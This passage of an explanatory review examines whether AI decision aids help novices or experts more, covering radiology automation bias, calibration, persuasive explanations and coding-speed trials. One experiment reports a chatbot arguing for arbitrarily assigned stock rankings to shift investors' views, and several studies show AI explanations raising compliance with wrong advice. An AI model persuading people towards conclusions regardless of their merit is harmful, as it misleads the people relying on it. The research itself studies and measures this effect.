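| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, had expected less experienced radiologists to be misled but was surprised that highly experienced ones were too, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

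These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions to their accuracy with wrong ones, so they do not include unaided accuracy or a value for b. Real tools may make different mistakes from those the researchers invented, and ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists unusually trusting.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* is a smaller study that allows a more direct estimate, because nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false mark they did so in only seven. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

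The number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell by about 63%, while the number for very experienced readers did not fall. There were few readers at each experience level, and a reader who stops rating a scan unremarkable has not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm. But the difference between the groups is in the same direction as in the mammography result.

Less expert people may also be easier to persuade when no answer is clearly wrong. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people who had invested in the stock market ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed their ranking with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation, regardless of the ranking's merits or the participant's first choice.

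Participants who called themselves beginners or intermediates moved an average of 1.40 points towards the chatbot's ranking, out of a possible four. Those who called themselves advanced or expert moved 0.96 points. About 52% of the less expert group changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the more expert group.

Neither difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and they had not planned the comparison as a main test. Three other differences did remain significant. The less expert participants felt more influenced by the chatbot, and their confidence in their own ranking rose by 8.8 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for the more expert participants. The more expert participants rated the chatbot as more ethical and sincere, even though they moved less.

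The experiment measures how easily people yield to an argument. Moving towards the chatbot's choice was not over-reliance, because all the rankings were defensible. The results suggest that less expert people yield somewhat more and may become more confident, even when the recommendation is arbitrary.

### Why experts discount good advice

People who resist bad advice benefit less from a tool if they also resist its good advice. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the most detailed study of how professionals combine their own judgment with AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. To find out why, the researchers compared these movements with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should change a probability.

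They identified two errors. The first is "automation neglect", giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own judgment. In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a disease has a 20% probability, or odds of one to four. The AI's prediction should multiply those odds by nine, to nine to four, or 69%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine. That brings her to three to four, or 43%, so she still concludes that the disease is probably absent.

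The second error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what she has already seen. Suppose she starts at 60%, or odds of three to two, because she noticed a shadow. The AI's prediction rests largely on the same shadow, so she should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which would bring her to 69%. If she treats the prediction as entirely new evidence and multiplies by nine, she ends at 93%. Even with automation neglect, which reduces the factor to three, she reaches 82%. A person can therefore underweight a tool in general and still become too confident when it agrees with her.

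Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if automation neglect were the only error, AI advice would always help, though less than it could. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can make advice harmful. Consistent with this, the radiologists improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Advice also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves and harmed those who were confident. They concluded that for most patients it would be better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone than to show the AI's prediction to the radiologist.

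Some resistance to AI advice is justified, however. Radiologists did better when they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. An expert who rejects advice because of information the tool lacks may be using her knowledge well.

Non-experts also stick to their first judgments. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. The participants then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, they moved towards the recommendation by only seven percentage points on average.

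Participants barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident estimate, and changed them most when it contradicted one. This held across ability levels, whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was. People with no special training also discount advice, so an expert's confidence is not enough to explain why she does.

### Knowing how good you are

Whether a person loses accuracy by discounting the AI's estimates depends on her calibration, meaning how well her confidence matches her accuracy. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, separated ability from calibration. They asked 732 people to judge 160 photographs and randomly gave some of them an AI's estimates for half of the images. They measured each person's ability and calibration on the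 other half to avoid regression to the mean.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people with similar calibration, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less. Among people with similar ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly ten points.

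Calibration affects which advice people accept. Overconfident participants lost more when the AI was right because they failed to follow it (a low a), while underconfident participants lost more when it was wrong because they followed it too readily (a high b). About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. The AI did better than 94% of people working alone, yet 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

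As among the radiologists, less able participants tended to be worse calibrated, which reduced the benefit to the people with the most to gain. AI narrowed the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of ability by 34%. In a simulation in which everyone was perfectly calibrated, the gap narrowed by 61%. The simulation assumes that better calibration would cause larger gains. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers did not train anyone to be better calibrated.

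These participants were not professionals, so "high ability" here means being good at guessing ages. Martin, who also co-authored the photograph study, reanalyzed data on radiologists and found the same two associations, but the one for calibration is fragile. It narrowly missed significance when all radiologists were weighted equally (p = 0.054) and clearly missed it in the largest of the three experimental designs alone (p = 0.17).

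An expert can have good reason to usually overrule a tool that contradicts her. If she is right 95% of the time and the tool 80%, most disagreements are the tool's mistakes. But if she is right only 75% of the time and believes it is 95%, the same habit makes her less accurate than she could be with the tool's help. If experience raises a person's confidence faster than their accuracy, it could therefore reduce how much they gain from a good tool.

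### Do a person and a tool beat the better of the two?

A person with a tool usually does better than the person alone, but on average does worse than the better of the person alone and the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

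The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. People using AI fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better, but the combination beat both by 0.46 when the people were better. The type of participant made no significant difference. A person's skill relative to the tool's therefore seems to matter more than whether researchers call her an expert.

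The analysis cites an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for three tasks. The figures for two of the tasks show the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain for people | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | 31% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 47% |

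People gained more accuracy on the hotel reviews, where they were weak, but less than the 18 points they would have gained by copying the AI. On the birds, they gained nine points, although copying the AI would have lowered their accuracy by eight. To do this, they had to tell much of its good advice from its bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Neither task compares experts with novices directly, but the bird result shows how knowledgeable users can benefit from a tool that is less accurate than they are.

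*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated successor by the same researchers that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. As before, people gained more when the AI was stronger than they were. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. However, the main pattern matches that of the earlier analysis and comes from almost entirely different studies.

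Both analyses report averages, so they do not give the percentage of people who, with the tool, beat the better of the person or the AI alone. The people studied also often had little chance to learn how good the tool was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

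In studies that provided both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the user and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result. But if feedback is the cause, then a and b are partly learned, and a novice could get better at using a tool by finding out where it fails, even before she gets much better at the task itself.

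## Do the tool's explanations help novices and experts differently?

Many decision-support tools explain their answers, for example by marking part of an X-ray, showing similar past cases, or writing a paragraph in support of a diagnosis. These explanations are meant to let users check the tool's reasoning and catch its mistakes, but they may also make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right.

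Both effects should depend on what the user already knows. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusual but harmless mole that an AI model labelled as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so this sounds convincing to anyone who knows only that rule. A doctor who knows that some harmless moles are also asymmetric has grounds to doubt it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, but for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

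People are also more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* In a reading experiment it describes, checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer without examining the explanation. By the same logic, an expert might skip an explanation because she can do the task faster herself, and a novice because he can't follow it.

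### How persuasion alone can raise accuracy

An explanation can make a novice more accurate without helping her judge the tool at all. Suppose it simply makes a user accept more of the tool's answers, right and wrong alike. If her chances of accepting a useful correction (a) and of giving up a right answer (b) both rise by the same amount d, the earlier formula for the gain implies that her accuracy changes by

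(1 − h) · t · d − h · (1 − t) · d = (t − h) · d,

where t is the tool's accuracy and h is her own. Such an explanation helps anyone who is less accurate than the tool and harms anyone who is more accurate. If the tool is right 85% of the time and d is 10 percentage points, a novice who is right 60% of the time alone gains 2.5 points. An expert who is right 85% of the time gains nothing, and one who is right 95% of the time loses one point.

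Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy whether an explanation improved people's judgment or only made them more likely to follow the tool's advice, so they have to look separately at the cases in which the tool was wrong.

### Correct advice with arrows on the X-ray

An early comparison of experts and non-experts had no such cases. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, asked 223 physicians in the US and Canada to review eight chest X-rays. Of these physicians, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it.

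Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis. The researchers had prepared this advice themselves, but told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For half of each participant's cases, they planned to add arrows marking the area that supported the diagnosis. They dropped two X-rays from the analysis because these never had arrows.

The arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). This is weak evidence that non-experts benefit more, because the gains are only about two points apart and the main analysis did not test whether they differ. The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as AI. On the hardest case, the arrows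 seemed to help them considerably too.

The bigger limitation is that all the advice was correct. Physicians counted as accurate if they agreed with it, so a doctor who agreed every time without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. In the formula, t is 1 and the term for spoiled answers disappears. The experiment therefore can't show over-reliance. We also can't tell from it whether the arrows helped doctors see the problem or made them trust the advice more because it looked precise. Gaube and colleagues suspected that wrong advice would have misled their participants, because physicians in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice.

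### When the diagnosis is wrong

A study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested both doctors and the public and included wrong advice from the AI. In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

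Overall, AI raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if they mainly persuade. They came out ahead because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If it had been right and wrong equally often and the effects had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by about four points with the written explanation and three with the prediction alone. The extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four kinds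 of help were not.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses from a photograph alone, with 34 possible skin conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without it, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5%. That share rose by 25.8 percentage points for doctors who saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points for those who also read a written explanation.

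Zewe reports in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This was true of the sample but may not hold for doctors in general. Clinicians did 8.1 points worse with the explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse to four points better. Only about 38 doctors received each of the four kinds of help.

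Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the doctors. It may have, but there is also a floor effect, because people who are rarely right have few right answers to lose. If the doctors' unaided accuracy was also about 11.5% on the images the AI got wrong, they could have lost less than 12 points. The public, who chose between only two options, could have lost about 70 points. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also be over-relying on the AI, but their accuracy score would not change.

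The doctors also rejected much good advice. If they had always put the AI's diagnosis first, their first answer would have been right about 79% of the time, but with AI it was right only about 33% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so they often listed it without ranking it first. Because the AI was far more accurate than they were on this task, a more persuasive explanation would probably have helped them.

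The researchers also recruited 320 medical students, because comparing people on the same task is a fairer test of expertise. The students deferred to the AI significantly more often than the doctors did (p = 0.037). However, the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the few images it got wrong would therefore count as deferential. Diagnostic skill may partly explain the gap between students and doctors. It may also partly explain why deferential members of the public had been less accurate than the others before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

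Experience may also protect doctors less when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But this comparison included very few doctors, and the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

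Experience did not protect people from a persuasive rationale when they judged new ideas. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. Screeners passed or failed each proposal with no AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

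Expert and non-expert screeners reacted to GPT-4's explanations in much the same way. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. The reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts in the application.

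Of the 228 people, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, though news reports have described them all as experienced evaluators. "Expert" meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, financial sponsor or reviewer. A sponsor may know the programme well without knowing much about health projects, so the experiment is a weak test of whether knowledge of the subject protects people.

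Still, the contrast between the two kinds of criteria suggests why expertise might protect a dermatologist more than a judge of new ideas. If experts resist bad explanations because they know facts that contradict them, expertise should help less where few facts could settle the question. But training does not guarantee protection even on a task with agreed answers. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, written reasons made both trained tutors and non-tutors follow more of the tool's wrong verdicts.

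The reasons did not improve the screeners' decisions either. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment that covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both forms of AI help led to better decisions than no AI, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the analysis, in which only the bare recommendation improved decisions. In this version, the reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced, and to overrule fewer of the AI's mistakes.

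A "mistake" here means a disagreement with the panel, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. But in all these accounts, the tool's reasons increased compliance without improving quality.

### Accuracy and the sense of understanding

Research on other tasks also finds that adding explanations to an AI's predictions does little to improve people's accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. (XAI means explainable AI.) People did better with predictions and explanations than on their own, but only slightly better than with predictions alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants.

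The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. A small average can also result from larger effects in opposite directions partly cancelling out, as with the public's skin diagnoses. The meta-analysis focused on explanations that show which inputs mattered, which similar cases exist, or what would have to change to alter the prediction, so it is less informative about the fluent prose of language models.

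Fluent prose can affect how people feel about a tool even when it doesn't help them. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test, with a chatbot to help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second group also saw a summary of its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers. A third group saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

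The summaries made people trust the chatbot more and find it more appealing, but didn't help them solve more problems than people who saw only answers. Those who saw full traces did worse. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, while a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied the full traces. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the models' writing may have differed in ways other than length. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because the same model produced both.

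All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and the group with full traces did so most. The overestimation was linked to how appealing people found the chatbot rather than to how much they trusted it. Perhaps people mistake the ease of reading an argument for their own grasp of the problem. The experiment measured confidence and performance with the chatbot present, so it doesn't show how much people could have explained afterwards without it.

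Explanations may help doctors more than the public to judge how sure they should be. In the skin experiment, the correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, a significant difference. Among the public, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. A doctor who can tell when her diagnosis may be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, so an explanation could be useful to her even if it does not improve her first diagnosis.

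## Who gains more in speed?

Novices tend to save more time per task than experts, mainly because they take longer without the tool. The difference is smaller, and sometimes disappears, when savings are measured as a share of unaided time. Some experts have become slower with AI, although the best-known evidence for this involves tools from early 2025.

### Asking, reading, checking and repairing

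A tool saves time only if the work it adds takes less time than the work it replaces. The user has to ask the tool for help and wait for an answer, read the answer, check it, and repair whatever is wrong, which can mean starting again by hand. So

time saved = unaided time − (asking + reading + checking + repairing).

In an invented example, a novice and an expert each use a coding assistant to fix the same fault in a company's billing program.

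| Minutes | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | 60 | 20 |
| Asking and waiting | 6 | 5 |
| Reading | 8 | 4 |
| Checking | 4 | 9 |
| Repairing | 6 | 6 |
| Aided time | 24 | 24 |
| **Time saved** | **36** | **−4** |

Both finish in 24 minutes with the tool, but the novice saves 36 minutes and the expert loses four. The expert asks and reads faster, but she spends more than twice as long checking because she knows more ways the fix could go wrong. Even if she checked as little as the novice, she would save only one minute. She gains less mainly because she needed only 20 minutes without the tool.

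Her checking may still be worth the time. If the novice misses a mistake that later takes a colleague 40 minutes to find and fix, the company loses more time than he saved.

Speed gains also depend on the type of tool. An image classifier runs automatically, while a chatbot or an agent takes time to instruct. Explanations add reading time, as they did in the tutoring experiment.

### Nine readers who became faster

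*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the brain-scan study in which false marks mainly misled inexperienced readers, also gives speed and accuracy at three levels of experience. Each level had three readers: trainees with six to twelve months in neuroradiology (inexperienced), certified radiologists (moderately experienced) and certified neuroradiologists (very experienced). They read the 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for only some of the scans, so practice should not favour either condition.

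In the table, specificity is the share of people without an aneurysm whom a reader correctly clears.

| Readers | Seconds per scan, without → with AI | Saved | Share saved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228.2 → 164.1 | 64.1 | 28% | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 156.5 → 126.2 | 30.3 | 19% | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 153.5 → 117.9 | 35.6 | 23% | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

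The inexperienced readers saved 1.8 times as many seconds as the very experienced ones, but their percentage savings were much closer, at 28% and 23%. The moderately experienced readers saved the least on both measures, so the savings did not fall steadily with experience. Each group's saving was statistically significant, but the researchers did not test whether the savings differed between groups. Even with AI, the inexperienced readers took longer than the other two groups did without it.

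The inexperienced readers were also the only group that found significantly more aneurysms with AI. They missed almost a third without it and none with it. Their specificity fell, although this could be chance (p = 0.20). A clearer drawback was that they recommended more follow-up MRI scans for harmless blood vessels that the AI had wrongly marked, in 21 of 30 such readings with AI compared with nine without it.

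Together, the three trainees saved about 64 minutes over their 60 aided readings but recommended 12 more unnecessary MRI scans, so a faster reading can create work for someone else. The researchers deliberately chose the study's scans so that half had a false mark, and the trade-off would be better in a clinic where false marks were rarer.

The instructions probably explain part of the time saved. Readers had to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and many trusted that a commercial product would miss very little. They may therefore have saved time by searching the rest of the scan less carefully. The researchers did not examine what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, which is when a less careful search would do the most harm.

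### Two readers who became slower

A different tool for the same job slowed its users down. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists in Lausanne, a junior with two years of experience in neuroimaging and a senior with 13, each read 100 brain scans with and without AI. An observer timed them with a stopwatch.

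With AI, the junior's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds (14%) and the senior's from 89 to 103 seconds (16%). Both increases were statistically significant, and they were almost the same size. The junior found 83% of the aneurysms with AI and 78% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the senior found 87% either way.

Di Noto and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra image readers had to look at and to the AI's false marks, which averaged 1.62 per scan and took time to dismiss. In the study with nine readers, the AI made only about one false mark for every two scans.

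The tool's accuracy may also have mattered. It found only 74% of the aneurysms by itself, fewer than either radiologist found without it, so neither could safely rely on it to search the scan. It therefore gave them more to read and check without replacing much of their work. With only one reader at each level, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of experience, but it shows that even junior radiologists don't always read faster with a tool.

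Speed and accuracy can also follow different patterns among the same people. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three spine surgeons to judge from 50 X-rays whether adolescents with a curved spine still had much growing to do, which affects whether a patient needs a brace.

With AI, the senior surgeon gained about as much speed as the two juniors. All three saved roughly ten to twelve seconds per X-ray, or 25% to 28% of their time. The senior's accuracy barely changed, from 86% to 88%, while the juniors improved from 78% to 88% and from 72% to 86%. Only the improvement from 72% to 86% was statistically significant.

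Some of the time saved may come from practice, because all three surgeons read the X-rays without AI first and with AI at least a week later. But practice would have to help the juniors and the senior about equally to produce such similar savings, and it would not explain why their accuracy gains differed.

### Customer-support agents

The evidence that novices gain more speed is stronger in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations.

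Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports that agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour overall. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more. Time per problem therefore fell by about 13% overall and 23% for this group. Agents with two months of experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant.

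The most experienced and skilled agents gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One likely reason is that the assistant was trained on millions of earlier conversations, including those of the firm's best workers. Its suggestions could show new agents what a good agent would say, but they offered the best agents little new and still took time to read.

The number of problems solved per hour rises both when agents work faster and when they solve problems they would otherwise have failed to solve. Some of the weaker agents' 30% gain may therefore be a gain in accuracy rather than speed.

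### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial in which experts lost time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

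The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could ignore the AI if they expected it to be unhelpful, but tasks still took 19% longer when it was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

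Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they also had to write prompts, wait for answers (about 4% of their time), and review and clean up the AI's code (about 9%).

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A developer who rejects a suggestion has still spent time asking for it, reading it and checking it, and may have saved none. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all its changes and wrote the solution himself. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

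All 16 developers were experts on their projects, so the trial did not compare experts with novices. But the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers rated as familiar, and several found the AI very useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

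This fits the invented example, in which the expert lost time because she was already fast. But it is only moderate evidence, because the study recorded familiarity only for the second half of the tasks and had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably.

Knowing a particular project well is different from being a practised programmer. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI reduced completion time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more hours a day on coding work were faster with AI. General practice may help people use a coding tool, while knowing the code in detail leaves less for the tool to add.

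### Feeling faster than you are

The developers in the METR trial did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Before starting, they predicted that it would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, a 20% reduction would mean about 48 minutes with it, but the measured result was equivalent to about 71 minutes.

They were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Their error was in judging how much the AI helped. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in task time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

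It is unclear why the developers felt faster. Some said working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for quicker work. Wrongly believing that a tool saves time can itself waste time, because the user then has no reason to stop using it.

The gap makes surveys of time saved hard to trust. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. AI lets people do many more tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an attractive dashboard that their project hardly needs.

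METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or too pessimistic. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. They could inspect the public work of two of the seven, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

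### What later tools have changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results are unreliable. The table compares the original trial's results with the later ones from METR (2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
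|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The best estimates for late 2025 are that AI saved time, but both intervals include no change. The true saving is probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some did not want to take part in the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand.

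Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to 20. If he submits only the eight short tasks, to avoid having to do a 20-hour one without AI, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so little time is lost to waiting. The time a task takes with AI is then mainly the time the developer spends giving instructions and checking and repairing the agent's work.

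METR (2026) tried to measure such work from 5,305 records of seven technical employees using the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Depending on the employee, the estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. The employee with the largest estimated saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

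The analysis treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, partly because employees used the agent for some tasks they would not otherwise have done, and partly because the model's estimates assumed a typical experienced engineer, while employees tended to work on their own specialities and would have been faster. Measuring everyone's saving against the same imagined worker also distorts any comparison of novices and experts, because it overstates the gains of people who are faster than that worker and understates the gains of people who are slower.

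People appear to work considerably faster with the newest tools than with those of early 2026. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

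The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore not a reliable measure of how current tools affect speed. METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and the pilot suggests further improvement since, but the size of the gain over working without AI remains uncertain. It is even less clear whether novices gain more speed than experts from current coding agents, because the developers in the second trial had a median of ten years of experience.

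### Time that someone else spends checking

When AI saves a programmer time, it can also create extra work for a colleague, because in most software teams another developer reviews each change before it becomes part of the product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times.

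Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Another study, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, also found that developers with AI produced far more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

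These results matter for comparing novices with experts, because reviewing code usually requires someone who knows it well. If a junior developer saves two hours with an agent and a senior colleague spends an extra hour reviewing the result, a study that times only the junior will report a two-hour gain, although the team saves only one hour. The senior developer also has less time for her own work.

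## Who gains more in the quality of their justifications?

No study has yet shown whether AI improves novices' or experts' justifications more. AI can make novices' written arguments more coherent, and on some legal tasks it may help the weakest students most. A mostly senior group of doctors also gave more complete answers about treatment when they used AI. But the trials that scored justifications either tested people at one level of expertise or had too few participants to compare two levels.

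### Scoring reasons separately from answers

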